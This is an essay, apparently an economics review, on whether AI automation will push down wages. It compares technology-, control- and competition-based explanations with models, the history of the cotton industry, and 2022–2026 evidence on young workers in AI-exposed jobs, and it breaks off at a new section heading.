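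When a machine can do a worker's job, the worker's wage can't rise above the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. If the compute needed to do an hour of a nurse's work costs $12, the nurse can't earn more than $12 an hour, since a hospital would otherwise use the machine. The same ceiling applies to jobs that could be automated but aren't. Because compute keeps growing while human work does not, labour's share of income tends to zero. Yet Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI.

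In the proof, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages, so competitive employers outside must pay at least as much. But "before AGI" here means an economy with no compute at all, whose workers need nothing except their own skills. Wages today depend partly on buildings, machines and land that mostly belong to others, and workers couldn't take those with them.

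In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage likewise ends where it would have been with no automation, which can still be far below today's wage. It falls from 1.40 units of output to 0.50, a drop of 64 per cent, when calculated from their simulations' starting values. The two models therefore conflict much less than their headline results suggest.

Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, but adds that the combined income from wages and those resources would still rise. Restrepo's reason is that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole but not of every person, since a tenant farmer, for example, owns labour but no land.

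It might also take a long time for the ceiling to limit wages. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains do at least 80,000 times as much computing as all the world's computers. If copying a person's work took as much computing as a brain does, AGI would at first be too scarce to replace many people. But many jobs may take far less.

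How automation affects workers also depends on whether compute or software is holding it back. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and software is the limit, each software breakthrough can spread at once, and workers with the affected skills may suddenly lose much of their pay.

### Will people still want people?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel that people will still want people. Many of us would rather watch human athletes than robots, and may feel the same about teachers, priests or waiters. If so, people might keep doing some work however good the machines became.

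Demand for services that only people can provide could support wages surprisingly well. Suppose output grows tenfold and customers spend 10 per cent of their income on these services. If nearly all of that money goes to the workers, they earn about as much as the whole economy used to produce, which is more than the two-thirds or so they received before. Korinek and Suh find something similar for "nostalgic jobs", their term for jobs that society reserves for humans. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became technically possible.

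But a mild preference for people would not be enough. Trammell and Patel count automation as full even if people still do some jobs, as long as customers find the machine-made alternative close enough that they don't shift their spending towards the human version as the machine version gets cheaper. Restrepo asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI as skilled as the world's best, available at any hour. Some would, but probably fewer as the human became relatively more expensive.

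Thompson's reply is therefore strongest where being human is part of what the customer is buying, as it is in sport. But a few stars take much of the money in sport, and most people could not earn a living from it. Care work and teaching would employ many more people, but customers might come to accept machines in those jobs. Nobody yet knows how much people would spend on human company in a very rich economy, and we can't work it out from the models.

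Thompson also doubts the scenario as a whole. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Thompson as finding it odd that AI could become so powerful while humans still controlled it and property law stayed as it was in 2025. That is a fair objection to forecasts of who will own what in a century, but it is no reason to expect wages to hold up.

### Does labour's share have to reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that Trammell and Patel jump from "machines will replace workers more easily" to "labour's share will go to zero". He argues that the second claim holds only under one of two extreme conditions: either capital and labour are perfect substitutes, or capital grows without limit because its return stays above what savers require no matter how much capital there is. Otherwise, capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 per cent and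 stop.

Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers require a further 3 per cent return, capital must earn 33 per cent a year for ever. The fall in hardware prices that Luduvice and Pinheiro measured suggests that 30 per cent is realistic. But the machines lose value because better ones are cheaper, which also makes capital easier to accumulate. When prices fall by 27 per cent a year, the same money buys 37 per cent more computing the next year.

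The first condition is less extreme than Albrecht suggests. In Korinek and Suh's model, people and machines become perfect substitutes at the margin once machines can do enough of the tasks (91 per cent in the example above), even if machines still can't do some of them. Labour also keeps some value under perfect substitution, contrary to Albrecht's claim that it would become worthless. In the last row of the table, workers still earn $50, the value of the capital that could do the same work.

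Albrecht is right that labour's share of income can fall to zero only if capital grows without limit, and a limited supply of land or minerals might prevent that. This is a good objection to Trammell and Patel's claim about shares, but it gives workers little reassurance about wages. When minerals limit growth in Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall even though labour keeps a positive share of income.

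### Who becomes poorer

Korinek and Suh assume perfect competition, with no monopolies. They also assume that one representative household holds all the capital and labour, which amounts to everyone owning an equal share. Wages still collapse in their models. The technology view is therefore right that wages can fall without anyone setting out to hurt workers, provided that machines can do nearly everything and people don't insist on human work.

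Average income can rise even when wages fall. At the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations, an average person receives 1.40 in wages and 0.73 from capital, a total of 2.13. If full automation arrived overnight, before anyone had built more machines, the wage would fall to 0.50 but income from capital would rise to 2.30, for a total of 2.80. The average person's income would rise by almost a third, while someone with no capital would lose 64 per cent of theirs.

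Between those two, a person would need about 58 per cent of the average holding of capital to break even. If the stock of capital then grew tenfold and everyone's holding grew with it, the figure would drop to about 4 per cent. For comparison, households in the bottom half in America own, on average, 2 per cent as much in listed shares as the average American household.

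## How employers' choices and market power shape job loss

The models in which wages fall without anyone wishing it mostly assume competitive markets, where employers have no power over pay. Real employers often have some, and they also choose which machines to buy. This leaves room for the charge at the centre of the control view, that owners will use AI against other people. In economic terms the charge could mean several things, and each would leave its own trace in the data:

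- *Taking workers' rents.* An employer uses a machine to avoid paying people more than they could earn elsewhere. The displaced workers then take a large pay cut in their next job, and the jobs that disappear are ones people rarely used to quit.
- *Paying less than the work is worth.* An employer with few rivals for its staff holds pay below what each worker adds to revenue. Economists can estimate that gap.
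- *Choosing a machine because it weakens workers.* A tool may make people easier to threaten, watch or replace even if it adds little to output. Pay then falls among workers who keep their jobs and produce as much as before.

### A machine that saves $2 and wastes $8

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work costs $28 an hour. If the firm buys the machine, it gains $2 an hour, while the worker moves to the $20 job and loses $10. The combined $8 is a loss to the economy as a whole, which now spends $28 on a machine to free a worker who produces only $20 of value elsewhere.

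Economists call this *so-so automation*, which displaces people but does the work little better or more cheaply than they did. A much better machine, costing $15, would save the firm $15 and still cost the worker $10, so society would gain $5. The firm will buy any machine that costs less than $30, but society gains only from those that cost less than $20.

A worker who owned the firm would refuse the $28 machine and buy the $15 one. Ownership can therefore change which machines a firm uses, as well as who receives the profit.

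The worker could offer to stay for $27, which would save the firm $3 instead of $2 and let the worker keep most of the rent. Sometimes a national union contract rules this out, or the firm pays $30 on purpose because people who fear losing a good job work hard without much supervision. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) assume that rents are rigid in this way, and they acknowledge that the waste disappears if workers and firms can always strike the best available bargain.

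The result also depends on why the job pays well. If the extra $10 compensates for danger, the worker loses nothing by moving to a safe job at $20, and the same $28 machine leaves society $2 better off.

### What lost rents did to American pay

Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure how much of this happened in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants, then estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over. They based this estimate on which of 49 industries the group's members worked in, how far they specialised in routine jobs there, and how much of the fall in each industry's labour share could be attributed to robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. When a group lost a further 10 percentage points of its tasks, its pay fell by about 20 per cent relative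 to other groups.

Separating lost rents from an ordinary fall in demand for people's work was harder. An ordinary fall in demand should reduce pay throughout a group, whereas lost rents should mainly hurt those who had the group's better jobs. The data fit the pattern expected from lost rents. For every 10 points of lost tasks, pay fell by about 16 per cent in the lower part of a group and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The fall was smaller at the very top, perhaps because machines could not do some of the best-paid work.

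Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that groups exposed to automation moved out of industries and occupations that paid similar people more, out of jobs whose loss usually led to a large pay cut, and out of jobs that people seldom quit. The low quit rates help to rule out the possibility that these jobs paid more only because they were unpleasant, since people would then have had no special reason to stay. Based on these measures together, the jobs that machines took over had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' time was worth elsewhere.

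On these estimates, automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in pay inequality between groups since 1980. Of this, 42 percentage points come from an ordinary fall in demand and 10 from lost rents. Automation cut real pay by 8 per cent for men without a college degree, but would have cut it by only 2.4 per cent if no rents had been lost.

Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent over the whole period, but moving people into less productive jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of that gain. The offset is 60 per cent if the lost jobs paid a 20 per cent rent, and 90 per cent if they paid a 35 per cent rent. With a 50 per cent rent, automation would have made the country less productive.

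The productivity figures are less certain than the inequality figures. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no data on what most machines saved, so they applied an estimate for industrial robots, 30 per cent, to everything. If the true saving was twice as large, lost rents would have offset less than half of the productivity gain.

These results only partly support the control view. Four-fifths of automation's effect on inequality did not depend on rents, and the rest could have happened without firms intending harm, since a firm that minimises costs will automate overpaid tasks first. But the results undermine the usual defence of automation, that it makes the country richer even if some people lose. Professionals may also be exposed, because the rate of lost rents was similar for workers with and without degrees. Doctors' pay, for example, may include a rent from licensing.

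### Employers with few rivals

Workers can also receive less than their work is worth. Economists call an employer's power to hold down wages *monopsony*, and Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, measure it by the *markdown*:

markdown = (what one more worker adds to revenue − the wage) / the wage.

If a worker brings in $25 an hour and earns $20, the markdown is 25 per cent, the amount pay would rise if the employer lost its market power. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) finds that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of the last euro they bring in, a markdown of about 27 per cent. A review of earlier research, *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), concludes that employers could typically pay about 12 per cent less than workers bring in, but notes that minimum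 wages, union contracts and ideas of fairness may stop them from going that far.

Employers may replace even underpaid workers with machines, because hiring one more worker can mean raising everyone's pay. Suppose a firm has ten workers at $20 an hour and needs an eleventh, who will come only for $21. If the firm has to pay everyone the same, the new hire adds $31 an hour to its wage bill, which is $21 for the eleventh worker plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten. The firm will therefore prefer a machine that does the job for $28 an hour, even though a person would do it for $21. Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023) model this in *Monopsony and Automation* and find that employers with power over wages have a stronger incentive to automate than employers who must pay the going rate.

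Rents and underpayment can both lead a firm to buy the same wasteful machine, but they need different remedies. A minimum wage of $21 would save the eleventh worker's job, because the firm would have to pay the other ten $21 anyway. But if the firm had to pay $32 to the worker who earns $30 and could earn $20 elsewhere, the machine would only become more attractive.

### Machines that weaken workers

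As in the doctors' practice, the threat of a machine alone can reduce pay. Byambasuren finds that exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. This is fairly direct evidence that machines can shift bargaining power and that workers' protections matter.

Surveillance can do the same. Suppose the firm paying $30 an hour to keep people motivated buys a monitoring system for $3 an hour per worker, which lets it pay $20 for the same effort. The firm gains $7 an hour, the worker loses $10, and society loses $3.

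In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe a call-centre company in Colombia whose software monitored people working at home, recorded them as idle if they stopped typing, and sent managers screenshots of anyone caught eating or looking at a phone. They also suspect that some managers automate to weaken a union or to make specialists easier to replace, much as James Nasmyth did after the strikes of 1851.

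Acemoglu and colleagues offer an example that fits the control view very well. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, many of them disabled, explains how to do a task and checks the result. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools are technologically similar and differ mainly in what their makers intended. But they say they don't know whether employers would make more money by using the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

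### The proposal for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, economists at MIT, think governments should encourage a different, *pro-worker* kind of AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only one of the five kinds of technology they distinguish clearly meets this definition.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on workers |
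|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Unclear, because output rises but prices may fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Expertise loses value and labour's share falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen meter lets a technician do what used to take a laboratory and a nurse or doctor | Newcomers gain, but existing experts may lose |
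| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need specialists to plan and maintain them | Expertise gains value and labour's share rises |

New tasks have created a lot of work in the past. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940. Some evidence suggests that the effect on workers also depends on the choice of machine. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025) cites a study by De Souza and Li, which found that robots reduced jobs and wages for low-skilled workers, while tools designed to complement labour raised both by as much.

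Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why the market may supply too few pro-worker tools, even if such tools are useful. Managers may care more about capturing rents or weakening unions than about raising output. Developers build what those managers will buy, and the leading AI companies already specialise in selling automation. Start-ups then design products to suit the same companies and customers. Many researchers also see a machine that outperforms people at everything as their field's highest goal, which draws effort away from tools that need a skilled user. Workers may also resist tools that require retraining.

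They suggest nine policy directions. Governments could use their buying power in health care and education, hire their own AI experts, direct research grants towards tools that work with people, and run prize competitions for developers. They could also stop taxing hiring more heavily than software purchases, enforce antitrust law against dominant AI firms, and give workers a voice in how AI is built and used. Finally, governments could protect workers whose expertise firms use to train AI, and loosen licensing rules, such as those that stop nurses from doing work reserved for doctors.

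### Is there a market failure to fix?

The economist Joshua Gans objects that this definition of pro-worker is unstable, since expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people a skill expands what workers can do but also makes the skill less valuable. Universal schooling had both effects with reading and writing, yet few people think schools are bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues count an AI teaching aid as pro-worker, but Gans argues that if it let many more people teach well, it would be an expertise-levelling technology, a category whose effects they call ambiguous.

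This seems right, although Acemoglu and colleagues say that expertise-levelling has large benefits. Ride-hailing apps show why the value of expertise is an awkward goal. Drivers no longer needed to know the streets, so many more people could do the job, but the average driver's earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average between 2000 and 2018. The total pay of all workers would be a better test, but it is hard to forecast for a tool nobody has used yet.

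Gans also objects that the proposal never clearly identifies what the market gets wrong. The price of fossil fuels left out the cost of pollution, but Gans sees no equally clear market failure with AI, only a "laundry list" of policies that the economists would like anyway.

So-so automation is such a fault, however. When a worker earns $30 but could produce only $20 elsewhere, the firm's price of labour is $10 too high. A $10 tax on machines would correct this, because the firm would no longer replace the $30 worker with a $28 machine but would still buy a $15 one. Gans has a better case against the remedies. Fairer taxes on hiring would narrow the gap, but prize competitions and government AI experts would not directly reduce it.

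To set the right tax, an official would also need to know how much of the $30 was rent and how much was compensation for danger. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, sides with Gans in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) and adds that planners lack the knowledge to pick technologies. Its example is cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. This is a good argument against choosing technologies one by one, but a weaker one against ending a tax advantage for machines, because that requires no forecast about any particular machine.

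### Can competing firms choose otherwise?

Even an employer who wanted to keep people might not be able to afford it. A firm that refuses the $28-an-hour machine has costs $2 an hour higher than rivals that buy it. If all of them buy it, competition makes them pass the $2 saving on to customers, but the worker still loses $10. This example supports the competition view without relying on the lost sales that drive Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

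But competition need not lead to automation. In the model in *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a firm that keeps its workers and uses AI to augment them can sell a more distinctive product, and this advantage is worth more when local customers have more to spend. Suppose the advantage is worth a tenth of local spending. If every firm keeps its workers, local spending is $1,000 and the advantage is worth $100, more than the $80 that the extra workers cost. If every firm automates, local spending falls to $700 and the advantage is worth only $70. Even if wages then fall so that the same workers cost $75, no firm gains by being the only one to rehire them.

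Either outcome can therefore sustain itself. A temporary rule or subsidy might move all the firms from automation to augmentation, and none would then have a reason to go back. In the simplest version of the model, however, this is true only when the number of workers AI can displace falls in a middle range. If AI can displace few workers, firms keep them anyway, and if it can displace enough, every firm automates whatever the others do. So employers may have a choice now and lose it as AI improves, which is roughly what the technology view predicts.

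### The power loom

The American Enterprise Institute is confident that higher wages will "eventually follow" if AI raises productivity. In the British cotton industry, higher wages took a very long time to follow. Between the early 1700s and about 1795, machines cut the work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours to 300. Hand spinners lost their jobs, but cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which families could learn easily and do at home. By some accounts, a weaver in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

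Factories then began to install power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that the average handloom weaver's pay fell from 20 shillings a week in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820 and little more than 6 by 1830. Real pay more than halved by 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind within two years. In an 1821 letter he gave the simplest form of the technology view, writing that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labour.

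The power loom probably doesn't explain all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay before 1820. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms that year, while the number of handloom weavers had grown by some 56,000 since 1806, to 240,000. That many newcomers to an easily learned trade would have pushed down pay even without the machine. Power looms spread much faster in the 1820s, but weavers were already poor by then.

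Employers had a great deal of power in these years. Factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had quit one another's mills, while the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Cotton factory workers earned about 10 shillings a week from 1806 to 1820, and their real pay hardly rose until about 1850, although productivity rose sharply. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers' lack of power was a critical reason they didn't share in the gains.

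However, weavers had no votes or bargaining rights during the boom either, and they were paid very well because the spinning machines had made their work scarce. Their pay became very bad as the technology changed, though control stayed much the same. Lack of rights may explain why factory workers gained so little from the new machines, but it can't by itself explain why handloom weavers' pay fell so far.

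Ownership and technology are harder to separate in spinning. Cotton spinners complained to Parliament in 1780 that small machines called jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" while the patent machines mostly belonged to the rich. But a jenny fitted in a cottage and multiplied what a spinner could produce by hand, whereas the patent machines replaced the spinner's skill and needed a factory, which few spinners could have owned.

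The historian E. P. Thompson stressed a different loss, that of independence and family life. Weavers at home had set their own hours, and the family worked, talked and ate together, while the factory imposed long hours under close supervision. By 1820 a handloom weaver earned about a fifth less than a factory worker, but most kept weaving by hand. Some historians think this shows how much weavers valued their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson think a lack of other jobs explains more of it, since factories employed only about 11,000 weavers at the time.

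Acemoglu and Johnson attribute most of the later gains to new kinds of work, on the railways and in engineering, repair and offices, and say that votes and trade unions helped workers claim a share. The timing suggests that new work came first. Real wages across the economy began to rise steadily in the mid or late 1830s, as railways spread and while most working men still had no vote. Cotton workers' wages did not begin to rise steadily until about 1850, so new work elsewhere was apparently not enough for them. After that, new jobs and new rights spread together, and we can't tell from the wage record how much each contributed. The unions' bargaining power also depended on the fact that mills and railways could not run without workers.

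## What AI has done to jobs and incomes by the end of 2026

The cotton machines' effects on wages took decades to unfold. The evidence on generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, covers only the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. So far, total employment has held up well, but young people have found it harder to get jobs in the occupations where AI can do the most work. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

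### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work language models could do, and split them into fifths.

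Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. If AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale, the losses should have shown up in these figures.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. For every 100 of them in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. In the other three fifths, 100 had become 110. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. (About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young people in exposed jobs were fired.)

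The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Firing seems to have had little to do with it. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. Some of those not hired presumably found other work, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 per cent. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 per cent.

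The way people use AI also seems to matter for employment. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on how often users ask its chatbot, Claude, to do a task for them and how often they work on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these data to compare occupations. In occupations where automation was more common by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less. Employment of workers in their forties grew about 2 points more in occupations where people tended to use Claude as a helper.

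One possible reason is that new graduates mainly offer knowledge from courses and textbooks, which language models also have, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. This fits the broad pattern, but the evidence about textbook knowledge is weak. Its link to slow hiring is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

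Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries, after inflation, were about the same for young recruits in exposed jobs as for other young recruits. People who stayed with one firm got slightly smaller rises if their jobs were exposed. However, the records cover only base pay, not bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up more of people's pay in the most exposed jobs.

### How much of the gap AI explains

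The 19 per cent figure is a description, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to call it the effect of AI. Its size depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison, for workers aged 22 to 25 | Shortfall in exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth against least exposed fifth, 2022 to 2026 | 18 points |
| The same, allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points |
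| The same, allowing for graduates, in a larger set of firms | 6 points (could be chance) |
| ADP firms, 2022 to 2024 only | 13 points |
| National survey, 2022 to 2024 only | 2 points (could be chance) |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, but it isn't clear that the adjustment is appropriate. It removes a real distortion if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of the effect under study if AI is good at exactly the work that graduates do. A gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, where it extends to workers up to age 30.

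The difference between the payroll data and the national survey is harder to dismiss. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than most American firms and have more people in jobs exposed to AI. Small new companies may have hired some of the young people whom large ones turned away. Either way, the 19 per cent figure is a poor estimate for the whole country.

Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, when much office work could continue from home, so some decline afterwards was likely. Relative to the least exposed jobs, they gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, but a return to normal can't easily explain the other 17, which came after November 2022.

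Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in US interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates tend to be in fields such as construction, which AI barely affects, and controlling for that sensitivity barely changes the 18-point gap. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked. The sensitivity measure predates 2020, though, and may not capture how the 2022 rises affected office work.

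Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that firms hire fewer juniors when nobody is in the office to train them. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that they found the two causes hard to tell apart, because exposure to AI and suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations. A large increase in either predicts a fall of 4 to 5 points in the share of new recruits who are junior. Lambert and Schindler find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. In the ADP records, however, the gap falls only from 18 to 15 points after a similar adjustment for remote work, and it also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

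AI probably explains some of the gap, because the decline has lasted so long and falls so heavily on young workers in jobs that AI can automate. Nobody has reliably estimated how much of the gap AI explains.

### France, Canada and elsewhere

France shows some signs of the same pattern. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports an apparent slowdown in youth employment but concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect, partly because firms have so far made only modest use of it. The first layoffs it links to AI are mainly in finance and IT. It adds that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they wanted for other reasons, so counts of layoffs "due to AI" are unreliable.

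Canadian evidence is more reassuring about AI's effect on jobs. In January 2026, Mehdi and Frenette reported in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment had generally grown since November 2022 both in jobs exposed to AI and in those that weren't, although it stagnated for coders under 30. In November, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

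That last finding explains much of the disagreement between the studies. At the American firms, employment of young people grew by 10 per cent in the less exposed jobs, which made the exposed ones look worse by comparison. In Canada, hiring was weak in both, so there was less of a difference to attribute to AI. *The Weakest Link*, a Canadian study from September 2026, attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and finds the worst of it among teenagers. Few teenagers work as accountants or programmers, so much of the rise must have a cause other than AI.

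The studies also measure different things. The American figure of 19 per cent covers everyone on the payroll at firms that survived the whole period, whereas Statistics Canada's November study measured hiring, which can fall without shrinking the payroll if fewer people leave. And the effects may have reached the United States first because many early users of AI are there and its labour market is flexible, as the European Central Bank suggests in a short analysis, *AI and the US Labour Market*.

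In several countries the adjustment has come through hiring, as it did at the ADP firms. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work since 2019, while the rate at which people leave or lose jobs has stayed about the same in exposed and unexposed occupations. Some of that added trouble may have come before ChatGPT, since the comparison starts in 2019. An Irish government report quoted in Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs* also finds changes mainly in hiring and entry.

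### Who has received the gains

If AI has made firms more productive without raising pay, the gains may have gone to owners or to customers. National accounts don't directly show who received them. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues point out that the accounts don't list AI separately, because statisticians count it as part of software, computers and data. Income from software-related assets has grown as a share of the total, but those assets include a lot of software unrelated to AI.

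The share of US income going to capital of all kinds has also risen. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve signs that machines are taking over as the source of economic growth. Its July 2026 update found no decisive evidence of this overall, but rated the rise in capital's share as "strong evidence". That rating compares recent figures with what would have been likely if the trend had stopped in 2010, so a rise that began long before ChatGPT still counts. Most people would want to see the trend speed up before attributing it to AI.

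Even the fall in labour's share is in some doubt. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, discusses research by Atkinson that finds no fall if the accounting rules stay the same throughout.

According to the same interview, an H100, a chip for running AI, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. For decades computing took a shrinking share of the economy, because it became cheaper faster than people found new uses for it. If rents stay high, the owners of chips will keep a good part of the gains, as Growiec and colleagues' model predicts for hardware once software stops being scarce. But the high rents could equally be due to a temporary shortage.

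Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, in which two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI. Over the next three years, firms expected larger productivity gains, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their prices. If they are right, most of the saving will go to owners or the remaining staff rather than to customers. That would suggest that firms have some market power, since strong competition should force prices down. But managers' forecasts are weak evidence. An earlier Banque de France (2026) article on a survey of euro-area firms found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services expected their employment to grow faster, perhaps because thriving firms can afford both AI and more staff.

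### Can machines make machines yet?

The technology view is about an economy that no longer needs human labour. Trammell has proposed using the *network-adjusted capital share* of products to see whether such an economy is approaching. This is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain.

Suppose a factory with no workers sells a computer for $100. Its owners keep $40, and the other $60 goes on parts. Of that $60, $30 ends up as pay for the people who made the parts, mined the metals and built the machines. Labour's share at the factory itself is zero, but workers further back in the supply chain receive $30 of the $100, so the network-adjusted capital share is 70 per cent.

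If the figure for robots and computers reached 100 per cent, capital could reproduce itself. Machines could build more machines without anyone being paid, and their number could grow as fast as materials and energy allowed. Trammell and Patel's forecast that owners will receive almost all income depends on something like this happening.

The figures do not yet show capital's share rising. The network-adjusted capital share of US electronics has stayed at around 50 per cent, according to the interview, so about half of what Americans spend on electronics still pays for people's work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that share flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and below the peak it reached earlier this century.

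This share is a better test of the technology view than the unemployment rate because it shows how far production depends on people. But it may give little warning, because it measures what people receive rather than how many tasks they do, and workers who do the last few essential tasks can command high pay. It also wouldn't reflect a technology that firms had developed but not yet installed.

### The missing comparisons

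Almost all of these studies compare occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones. Testing the three views against each other requires comparing the same AI under different owners, unions or laws, and hardly anyone has published such a comparison for generative AI. There is better evidence for industrial robots, but they are a different technology.

Comparisons between countries come closest to testing whether control of the tools matters. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, finds that employment in sectors exposed to AI has held up better in Canada than in the United States. It attributes current trends mainly to the business cycle, since employment and output have slowed together in exposed and unexposed industries alike. Canada is also more unionised, which would fit the view that control matters, and American firms may have adopted AI sooner. With at least three differences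 between the two countries, the comparison can't show which one explains the gap.

A useful study would link payroll records to three facts about each employer: which AI tools it uses and since when, whether a union contract or works council covers its staff, and who owns it. It would have to measure total pay, including bonuses and shares, and hiring by age, because a count of dismissals would miss most of what has happened so far. It should also record how many close rivals each employer has, to test the competition view.

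Even then, firms that adopt AI differ from firms that don't. A growing company may buy AI and hire people for the same reason, while a struggling one may stop hiring before its software arrives. The best opportunity to study the effects might be when a supplier turns on a new assistant for all its customers on the same day. Researchers could then compare unionised with non-union firms, or worker-owned with conventional ones, without the results being skewed by which firms chose to buy it. There may be too few worker-owned firms for a precise answer. Adding questions about ownership and union contracts to the central banks' existing surveys would be a cheap first step.

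### The three views after four years

The contrast between using AI to automate work and using it to complement workers gives some support to the control view. Jobs for young people have declined where AI replaces the worker's effort, but not everywhere that people use it. However, the Claude data don't show that managers had a choice. Some work is easy to hand over entirely to AI, and a kinder employer might have done the same.

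There is less support for the claim that employers are using AI to take workers' rents. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of earlier automation, people lost good jobs and took large pay cuts. At the ADP firms, by contrast, experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs, and those who lost out were never hired, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. This pattern also weakens the case for some remedies that supporters of the control view favour, because a veto over dismissals would not help applicants who never got an interview.

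There is little evidence on the competition view, and none of the studies separates firms with many rivals from firms with few. Total employment has grown, so the collapse in spending that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe has not appeared, but in their model the collapse can start slowly or quickly.

The technology view isn't refuted by the fact that wages have held up and machines still can't make machines without people, because its supporters never said that partial automation would ruin workers. In the earlier example based on Korinek and Suh's model, labour still receives about 65 per cent of income when wages peak, just before they collapse. Someone who studied that economy only up to the peak would see pay rising and couldn't tell from the wage data whether automation was about to stop.

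## Giving workers a say over the machines

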